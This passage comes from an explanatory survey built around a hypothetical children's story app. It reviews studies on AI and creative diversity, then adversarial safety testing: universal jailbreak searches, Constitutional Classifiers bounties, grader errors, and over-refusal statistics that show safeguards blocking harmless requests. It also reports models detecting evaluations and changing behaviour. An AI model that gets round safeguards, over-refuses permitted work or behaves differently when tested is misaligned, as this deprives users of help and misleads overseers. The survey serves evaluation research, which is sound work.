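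Dhingra warns that training a model for one purpose can make it worse for another, and cites evidence that reward models trained for safety penalise African American English. Dhingra describes such conflicts but does not propose a way to resolve them.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, treats the loss of diversity as a safety problem in its own right. On this view, models amplify whatever dominates their training data, and post-training then deliberately narrows their outputs further. People already underrepresented in the data disappear from the outputs first, and everyone loses the unusual ideas they might have contributed. Rios-Sialer adds that giving up diversity doesn't guarantee safety, since narrow fine-tuning on harmful tasks can make even a safety-trained model behave badly in general.

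In the paper's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story's opening made the nurse a man, same-sex relationships became more common. When the opening mentioned a "nurse and his partner," the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse the woman. The experiment covered only one model and one prompt, and the paper supports its larger warnings about a gradual narrowing of human culture by argument rather than measurement.

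Dhingra and Rios-Sialer disagree partly over the meaning of "safety". Dhingra uses it for reliable adherence to rules, which makes uniformity good almost by definition, while Rios-Sialer includes harm to people whom a model leaves out. They differ less in practice, since both accept that the importance of a variation depends on context. Rios-Sialer also wants the people affected to have a say in which variation matters. The harder problem is limiting uniformity to the places where it is wanted. If the story app's makers train its model on gentle stories that all feature a mother, a father and two children, the model may learn that such a family is part of being gentle. They could check by counting the kinds of families in its stories before and after the training.

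## Studies with people: creativity under constraints and with AI help

The story app might also help children write their own stories, with the tortoise offering ideas. The variety of the stories would then depend on how people respond to constraints and to the model's suggestions, as well as on the model.

### Constraints on people

Acar, Tarakci and van Knippenberg (2019), in *Creativity and Innovation under Constraints*, reviewed 145 studies from leading management journals. They distinguish input constraints (shortages of time, money or materials), process constraints (rules about how to work) and output constraints (requirements for the result). The app's grammar is an output constraint. Its approved word list is one too, but it also resembles an input constraint because it limits the available materials.

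The review proposes that creativity rises with moderate constraints and falls with severe ones. Without constraints, people tend to take the "path of least resistance" and reuse a solution they already know. A moderate constraint can rule out that solution, and people may enjoy the challenge of finding another. A severe one leaves too little to combine. For example, cutting twenty story elements to ten reduces the number of possible pairs from 190 to 45.

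Several studies of time pressure found this rise and fall. For output constraints, the direct evidence for a curve comes from two qualitative studies, one of an engineering design process and one of research teams. Much of the other evidence on output constraints concerns regulations and patents, which are very different from the limits on a bedtime story. The curve is also hard to test without a common scale of strictness, because studies that find a benefit, a harm or no effect could each cover a different part of it. The app's makers therefore can't use the review to judge whether three pages and an approved word list are moderate or severe constraints.

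### Rhymes with a required word

In *The Green Eggs and Ham Hypothesis*, Haught-Tromp (2016) tested how a small constraint affects creativity. The title refers to a Dr. Seuss book written with only 50 different words. Sixty-four students each wrote eight two-line rhymes for greeting cards, with messages such as "Happy birthday" and "I am sorry". Four of the rhymes had to include a given noun, such as "frog" or "vest", and the other four did not. Half of the students wrote the rhymes with required nouns first, and half wrote them last. Three judges, who did not know the hypothesis, rated the rhymes for creativity from 1 to 10.

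After excluding five students, mostly for not following the instructions, the average ratings were 5.18 with a required noun and 4.29 without. The order made a large difference:

| | Written first | Written second |
|---|---|---|
| Required noun | 5.23 | 5.14 |
| No required noun | 3.83 | 4.80 |

The first column is the cleaner comparison because those students had not yet tried the other task. The gap there is 1.40 points. It shrinks to 0.34 in the second column, mainly because students who had practised with required nouns later wrote better rhymes without them. One student with no required noun and no such practice wrote, "I sincerely apologize, / I am not telling lies."

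In a second experiment, 48 students wrote down the first four nouns that came to mind and then used them. The ratings were 5.13 with a noun and 4.36 without, so the constraint helped even when it was self-imposed. In earlier experiments, reported in *The Role of Constraints in Creative Sentence Production* (Haught, 2015), people wrote more creative sentences about line drawings than about the corresponding nouns. This also fits the idea that a more specific prompt helps.

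Haught-Tromp explains the benefit through memory. A birthday brings to mind cake and candles, and a writer who starts from these soon reaches a cliché. The word "frog" brings a second set of associations, and the writer has to connect the two. The experiments did not measure this process. They also compared only one required noun with none, so they can't show at what point adding more would start to hurt creativity. The judges could see the nouns, and may have found a frog in a birthday card creative simply because it was unexpected.

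### Blocking the obvious answer in a model

A language model has something like an easiest answer, namely its most probable one. But blocking it does not always increase variety. Suppose two models choose a hero from four animals, and the software bans hedgehogs:

| | Hedgehog | Rabbit | Owl | Fox | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Model A, after the ban | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
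| Model B | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.6 |
| Model B, after the ban | 0 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.6 |

Model B just replaces its most likely animal with the second most likely, much as Parikh's models did when asked for an unusual fruit. A person who can't use their first idea may also search for longer, but masking doesn't make a model do so.

A required word is more likely to work, because it changes the text on which all later probabilities depend. In the molecule experiment described earlier, an extra requirement increased one model's variety. However, a model that starts each story in a new conversation has no equivalent of the students' practice effect.

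The rhyme experiments also did not measure how much the rhymes differed from one another, since the judges rated each rhyme separately. If every student had received the word "frog", each rhyme might have been more creative, but the rhymes might also have been more alike. Studies of people who use AI have found these two effects together.

### Writers who share a model

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an early and influential experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They had 293 people in the United Kingdom each write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, at first without knowing about the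 AI.

The table shows the changes relative to people who worked alone. "Usefulness" means a story suits its audience and could become a publishable book. Similarity is the cosine similarity between a story and the average of the others in its group, multiplied by 100.

| Measure | One idea available | Five ideas available |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
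| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The rise in similarity is small on the 100-point scale, but it is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among people who worked alone. Stories in the AI groups were about 5 percent more similar to GPT-4's ideas than stories by people who never saw one, which suggests that writers stayed close to those ideas.

The writers had first taken the ten-noun divergent association task. Those with low scores gained most, as the novelty of their writing rose 10.7 percent when five ideas were available, while those with high scores gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use the model, but readers get less varied writing when everyone uses it.

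The experiment randomly assigned which writers could request ideas, so it is good evidence that the ideas caused both changes. It is more limited evidence about AI help in general, because the stories were very short and writers could not change the prompt or reply to the model.

### A pooled estimate

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 estimates from 19 studies of how much more alike people's work was when they used generative AI than when they worked without it. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations, which is small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an average piece of AI-assisted work would be more similar to its peers than about 63 percent of unassisted work is to its own. Publication bias did not explain the effect.

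The effect was larger for tasks that restrict the subject, such as proposing improvements to public transport, than for open-ended ones, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A constraint that helps an unaided writer avoid clichés might therefore make AI-assisted writers more alike, perhaps because a defined problem leads the model to the same few solutions. But this comparison is between studies that also differed in their participants, models and measures, and people were not randomly assigned to tighter or looser tasks across the 19 studies.

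Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect also appeared in comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and that people's work remained more alike in new tasks after they stopped using AI. Both results rest on few studies, and the researchers call the second one preliminary. If the second result holds up, practice with a model would have the opposite kind of aftereffect from practice with a required noun. The analysis mostly covers tools that write text, so it provides little evidence about other fields, such as music.

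### Style in 880,000 texts

Outside experiments, people choose when to use AI and what to use it for. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. One part followed Reddit stories, local news articles and computer-science abstracts from January 2018 to November 2024, except for the news, which ended in November 2023. For each month, the researchers calculated the variance of a writing-complexity score. A high variance means that some people write much more simply than others.

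After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance began to fall, or fell faster, in all three collections. The cause is less certain, partly because variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release. The share of texts that a detector classed as AI-written predicted later falls in variance for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. For Reddit, the prediction used data from the previous 20 months, which is a lot to fit to a series of only 83 months. The kinds of people who post stories may also have changed over those years.

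Sourati and colleagues avoid this problem in a second part of the study by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro polish human texts written before ChatGPT. Across their collections and models, rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21 to 50 percent (11 to 29 percent in standard deviation). Meaning changed little, with an embedding similarity above 0.95 between the original and rewritten text in 87 percent of cases. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, software that predicts an author's personal traits from their writing was about six percentage points less accurate after the rewriting.

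These results concern style, whereas the story experiment found convergence in content. The difference may depend on when the writer uses the model. A writer who asks for an idea starts from the model's plot, while a writer who asks for polishing has already chosen one. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, propose a third pattern, in which AI makes the language more varied but the ideas more alike. For the children's app, polishing seems safer than asking for ideas if the makers care most about plots, but it could still make a six-year-old and a ten-year-old sound the same.

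### Human stories and model stories

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared whole plots instead of style. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, with two popular human stories for each. The stories in each pair appeared within 15 minutes of each other, so neither author was likely to have copied the other. Ten models then wrote two stories per prompt. A judge compared two stories with a reference story and chose the one with the more similar narrative.

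People judged 100 of these sets, and pairs of judges agreed 86 percent of the time. When the reference story came from one model, they chose a story by a different model over a human story in 91 percent of judgments. When a person wrote the reference, they still chose the model's story over the other human story in 73 percent of judgments, although this figure covers only 11 sets.

An automatic method that agreed with people 82 percent of the time extended the comparison to all ten models. Given a human reference, it chose the other human story over a model's story only 30.8 percent of the time. A GPT-5 judge compared smaller groups. In its most confident choices, the only ones kept, it chose the other human story 6.8 percent of the time against the largest models, 21.6 percent against mid-sized ones and 50 percent against small Olmo 3 models.

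A human story can resemble a model's story more than another person's if the model writes something close to the average of the human stories. If four human stories sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and a model always writes the story at the centre, the model's story is about 1.4 from each human story, while the human stories are at least 2 from one another. Thennal D K and Hatzel similarly interpret large models as writing an average story that is close to many human ones but lacks their range. The small models' stories were also similar to one another, but further from anything people wrote.

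The researchers tried two common remedies. In the first, the models took turns writing stories. Each was given all the earlier stories by models in its group and told to write something as different as possible. A model's own stories became less alike, but model stories still resembled one another far more than they resembled human ones. The second remedy changed the sampling settings for three Olmo 3 models. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Given a choice between a second story by that model and one from elsewhere, the judge picked the model's own story 99.2 percent of the time at 0.2 and 76.9 percent at 1.0. The models with preference training barely changed. Top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, had no consistent effect.

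Neither remedy made the model stories as varied as the human ones, but the test could have missed smaller gains. It records only which of two stories is closer to a third. If the model stories all moved apart by the same proportion but stayed far from the human ones, the results would not change. The automatic judge used in these tests was also the weakest of the three automatic methods, and its choices matched people's 77 percent of the time. Other remedies, such as asking for several stories at once, have raised diversity on measures of how far apart the stories are.

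### Different prompts for different writers

People who share a model often also share a prompt. Doshi and Hauser used identical wording for every request for an idea on the same topic, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompt. They suggest that a future study should vary the prompts.

Evidence from models working alone suggests that this could help. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that adding individual author biographies to prompts for literary fiction lowered the average similarity between the resulting texts from 0.682 to 0.580. Sets of varied personas have had comparable effects. But people choose among a model's suggestions and rewrite them, and they might return to familiar plots even from unusual starting points.

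The app could test this by giving some children the same required word and others a different word each, with and without the tortoise's ideas. Different words would make the stories differ even without AI, so the fair comparison for assisted children with different words is unassisted children who also got different words. If the assisted stories were just as varied and readers liked them at least as much, individual constraints would have prevented the loss of variety across the group that comes from sharing a model.

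## Adversarial tests of whether constraints hold

Some children who write stories with the tortoise will try to get it to write a gruesome one. An adversarial test measures how well a constraint holds against people trying to break it.

### What a test has to specify

A failed attempt to break a constraint is weak evidence that it holds unless the testers report what would have counted as a break, what access they had and how hard they tried.

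For the story app, "frightening" is too vague to test. The makers could instead count a violation whenever a character dies, gets hurt or is still in danger on the last page. Two readers would then usually agree on whether a story contains a violation, although the definition leaves out some things that upset children, such as a friend moving away.

People have different levels of access to a model. A child can only type into a text box, a developer can also write the system prompt, and someone with a copy of the weights can retrain the model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which summarises two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone with the weights can cheaply remove trained refusals and switch off separate filters. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, puts open-weight models at about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

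The budget covers attempts, hours and skill. Ten hours from a bored seven-year-old and ten hours from a professional are different tests.

### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

The simplest test sends the same prompts to every model. In January 2026, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, compared 32 open-weight models from 13 families in this way. They used about 22,000 prompts and 56 known attack methods, and made 4.6 million calls to the models. Their main measure was

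attack success rate = unsafe responses / harmful prompts

A response counted as unsafe if either the final answer or the model's written reasoning was harmful. That is reasonable for studying a model's tendencies, but the story app's makers would care only about the pages a child sees.

Li and colleagues took each model's highest attack success rate across several attack settings on each of five collections of prompts, then averaged the five rates. Two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and a Qwen3-Next reasoning model had the lowest averages. Training and the ability to reason mattered more than size. The attacker's access also mattered. Seed-OSS-36B's rate rose from 0.6 to 96.5 percent when the attacker controlled more of the text than an ordinary chat user can.

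Developers can run a fixed test on every model and rerun it after each update. But they can also train a model to resist the attacks in the test, whereas a real attacker who fails will try different ones.

The tester's skill makes a large difference even when the attacks are fixed. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested jailbreaks, which are prompting methods meant to get past a model's safeguards. The researchers made 1,000 by combining known methods at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the harmful requests in any one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

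| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

None of these attacks adapted to a model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, but noted that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

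Testers at the UK AI Security Institute do adapt their attacks. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that they had needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI had identified. Some weeks later, GPT-5.5 resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in between, so the two tests did not cover exactly the same system. Still, resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model would resist an expert who has six hours to develop a new one.

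### Success rate, time and universality

An attack success rate depends on which attempts are counted in the denominator. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of prompts that people had used to attack a protected model and ran them on other versions of it. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16 percent of the prompts, probably because the testers had often changed the question into something less harmful. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to about 14 percent, and adding separate classifiers lowered it to 0.5 percent. Safety training therefore stopped very few of the attacks, although someone who saw only the 14 percent figure might think it had stopped 86 percent of them.

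Time to first failure is how long a tester works before finding a violation, and it can also be expressed as a cost. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and depend on the method of calculation. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24, while a calculation in the full report that discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming each jailbreak gives $206. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

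Universality is the share of different requests on which one attack works. It matters most when the harm takes many steps. If an attack has an independent 60 percent chance of getting a good answer for each step of a ten-step dangerous project, it will cover all ten only 0.6 percent of the time. In a children's story app, one gory page is enough to upset a child, so the app's makers should care more about the first failure than about universality.

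### How a faulty grader distorts the results

Large tests need software to decide which responses are violations. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic grader against people's labels for 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the acceptable responses and missed 23.6 percent of the violations. With those errors,

recorded rate = 0.764 × true rate + 0.023 × (1 − true rate)

A true rate of 50 percent would appear as 39 percent, and 1,000 harmless responses would produce about 23 false alarms. Testers can calculate the true rate from the measured one, but only if the test responses resemble those that people labelled.

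The same errors affect time to first failure. A false alarm makes the measured time too short, and a missed violation makes it too long. If a tester found a violation every 10 hours on average, a grader that missed 23.6 percent of them would record one about every 13 hours.

The grader's errors affect the measure of universality most because it depends on a threshold. At these error rates, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to reach the 75 percent threshold. The grader missed a third of the violations in biology, so an attack that always worked there would be recorded as working on only about 67 percent of requests. The threshold could still be reached, since the error rate varies between attacks and FAR.AI's test recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. But the random search found none in biology for any of the four models in the table,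 and the grader's errors may be part of the reason.

Li and colleagues had their grader judge each response nine times and took the majority verdict, which reduces random errors. If each vote had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong about 0.1 percent of the time. Voting doesn't correct consistent errors, so if the grader consistently misclassifies sinister fairy tales as harmless, the majority verdict will be wrong too.

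Human testers may also learn to satisfy the grader instead of breaking the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues found that the testers behind the most successful reports in their study mainly did this, getting answers that earned points on the grader's checklist but were much less useful than an unprotected model's.

### When nothing fails

Suppose that n independent attempts each have the same probability p of causing a violation. The probability that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible, set this equal to 5 percent:

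(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. (This is the repeated-sampling formula from the section on safety and diversity, solved for p.)

If the app writes 300 stories without a violation, the exact 95 percent upper bound on its violation rate is 0.99 percent, and the approximation gives 3/300, or 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, a million stories would include about 10,000 with violations. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 stories without a violation. If the grader misses 23.6 percent of violations, the 300 stories count as only about 229, and the bound rises to 1.3 percent.

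The calculation works if the test requests are a random sample of the requests the app will receive, and if no result affects the next attempt. An adaptive tester breaks both conditions. Their 300 attempts may be 30 variations on each of ten ideas. If all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the effective sample size is ten, and the upper bound is 26 percent. The tester also learns from earlier attempts, so attempt 300 may be far more likely to succeed than attempt 1, and there is no single p to bound. It is more honest to report the effort, for example that six people with a given level of skill each spent ten hours and found nothing.

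The bound does apply to FAR.AI's random search. None of the 1,000 random combinations was universal for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of universal combinations is probably below 0.3 percent. Timm and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to estimate that finding a universal combination would cost more than $14,200.

This bound does not cover attacks chosen in other ways. For Grok 4.5, the random sample implies that 5 to 8 percent of combinations are universal, but 77 percent of the expert's combinations were. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that a clean result does not certify a model as secure.

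### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, has a language model generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. The output classifier updates its score with every token and can stop an answer partway through.

In the main test, 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system was designed and could earn up to $15,000 per jailbreak. An answer counted if its checklist score was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

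None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. One report had seemed to contain all ten answers, but a software bug had let testers see up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the bug.

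This prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7 percent more computing power. It blocked more than 95 percent of a fixed set of attacks, compared with 14 percent for the same chatbot without classifiers. But it covered only chemical weapons, and the human testers never attacked it. They spent their 4,720 hours on the prototype, so quoting that figure with the 0.38 points would make the safeguard seem less disruptive than the evidence shows.

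*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the original design found four jailbreaks that got answers to every target question at the half-detail standard, after an average of 27 hours' work. The researchers then built three replacements, the first of which was a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request. The final version starts with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the chatbot's own activations that takes almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of exchanges to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the probe doesn't refuse exchanges itself.

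The table shows the number of serious breaks, which are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard. The compute figures are relative to the original design.

| System | Serious breaks | Per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
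| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the original system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of 3.7 serious breaks, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. This calculation assumes that the queries were independent, which they were not.

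Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious break, which took 30 hours, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions. Testers in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak for the system with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The programme's result was accurate only for what one group had found with one budget.

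A count of breaks also doesn't measure how useful each one is to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that two attacks on Claude Opus 4 lowered its score on a hard science test from 74 percent to 49 percent under one and 32 percent under the other.

### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so its most informative measure is how long its experts need to break a system. In biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart, they broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, but needed a new attack and more than 7 hours to break the second.

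This progress is uneven. According to Davies, breaking one model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models also do not tend to be safer. Across the models in a public competition, capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack.

Extensive work on defences hasn't stopped testers from breaking them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 hours of processor time spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security site Penligent. OpenAI fixed the particular attacks that the institute reported. Attackers' tools are also improving, so a measured time to first failure goes out of date even if the model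 stays the same. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

The story app needs its own test because companies concentrate on different dangers. On deliberately difficult prompts involving gore, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable responses 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the cheapest GPT-5.6 model and 88 percent for the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI ran this test without its separate safeguards. In ChatGPT, it adds further protection for users it believes are under 18, which an app built on the same model might not have.

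### Over-refusal and lost variety

A model that refused every request would do very well on most of these tests. Neither FAR.AI's ranking nor the comparison of 32 models penalizes over-refusal. Measures of how much a safeguard blocks can also make an overcautious safeguard look good. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but some of that activity may be harmless. The company acknowledges the inconvenience to legitimate users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

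Since ordinary requests seldom resemble forbidden ones, a harder test of over-refusal uses harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. *Refuse without Refusal* used two sets of look-alikes and two sets of harmful requests to compare versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in the answers used for safety training:

| Safety-training answers | Harmful requests answered | Look-alikes answered |
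|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and a reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

The first version looks excellent when judged only on the harmful requests, but it refused about 60 percent of the harmless ones. The last version answered about twice as many harmless look-alikes, but it also answered slightly more of the harmful requests.

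None of these adversarial evaluations measured diversity. Janiak and colleagues measured safety and diversity together, but they used fixed prompts and had no testers trying to get past the safeguards. A filter that discards bad stories and tries again reduces variety only by blocking good stories, but the loss can be serious even when the over-refusal rate is low. If 1 percent of the app's stories are about friendly wolves and the filter blocks all of them, the over-refusal rate is only 1 percent, but children get no stories about friendly wolves.

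### What each technique can guarantee

| Technique | What software can guarantee | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar-constrained decoding | Every finished story has an allowed form | What the story means |
| Curated source | Which documents the makers supply | Whether the story keeps to them |
| Activation steering | The change to the activations | What text results |
| Persona conditioning | The description is in the prompt | Whether the model stays in character |

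A correct grammar guarantees that the output has the right form for every request, so there is no failure rate to estimate. Tests should look for mistakes in the grammar and bugs in the surrounding software, like the one that released 128 extra tokens. They should also check that the grammar allows a refusal, since the forced-choice study found more harmful answers when the format did not.

Someone would have to read every story a grammar allows to guarantee that all of them are gentle, and no one can read 64 million sentences. The makers could instead read 50 complete stories and keep them to replace any generated story that a filter rejects.

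The other techniques need content tests that target their weak points. For a curated source, testers should try unsuitable passages, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use forbidden information when the prompt supplied it. For steering, they should try the requests most likely to produce menacing output. For a persona, they should hold long conversations, because prompted characters tend to fade over time.

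### Models that recognise tests

Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but in a few cases a model detected that it was being evaluated and changed its behaviour.

If a model recognised half of all tests as tests and broke no constraints in those, a true violation rate of 1 percent would appear as 0.5 percent. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

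One remedy is to make tests from real use. OpenAI took past conversations with users' permission, removed the final reply from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. It used the new replies to forecast how often particular violations would occur, such as harassment in about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, whose real rates it knew, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method estimates failures in ordinary use well, but it can't replace adaptive testers, because few past users tried as hard as an expert would to break the constraints.

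A grammar doesn't have this problem, since it blocks the same tokens whether or not the model suspects a test.

### A test plan for the story app

The app's makers could test its safeguards in six steps:

1. **Define a violation.** Software checks the title, pages and word list. For content, the rule is that no character dies, gets hurt or is still in danger on the last page. Two people label the same 300 stories, half of them written to break the rule, and revise the wording until they nearly always agree.
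2. **Check the grader.** The makers run a model judge on those 300 stories to measure its errors. In later steps, people read every story it flags and a random sample of the rest.
3. **Test ordinary use.** They draw 3,000 requests at random from a trial with families who have agreed to this, and generate one story for each.
4. **Hire adaptive testers.** Three people with experience of jailbreaking and three primary-school teachers, who know what children try, get ten hours each. They use only the app's text box, but they know how the safeguards work, and they earn a bonus for each new kind of violation.
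5. **Measure over-refusal.** The makers send 200 harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as stories about a shooting star, a ghost who fears the dark or a wolf who becomes a dentist.
6. **Measure variety.** For each of 20 requests, they generate stories with and without the safeguards until they have 50 acceptable ones of each kind, then count the different plots.

Suppose they try a loose and a strict version of an output filter, with these invented results:

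| | Loose filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 3,000 ordinary stories | 3 | 0 |
| 95% upper bound on the rate | 0.26% | 0.10% |
| Median time to a tester's first violation | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Testers who found none in ten hours | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused | 2% | 19% |
| Different plots per 50 acceptable stories (31 without a filter) | 30 | 22 |

The strict filter is safer, but it refuses nearly a fifth of the look-alikes and removes almost a third of the plots. Before choosing between the two, the makers should read what the strict filter blocked. If most of it is harmless stories about wolves and ghosts, they can borrow the two-stage design and send flagged stories to a slower, more accurate check instead of rejecting them. They would then repeat the tests with new requests and new testers, because they have already adjusted the filter to the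 old ones.

Even after a clean result in step 3, there could still be up to 1,000 violations in a million stories. The makers should therefore give parents a button for reporting a story, add the request behind each reported story to a fixed set, and rerun that set whenever the model or a safeguard changes.
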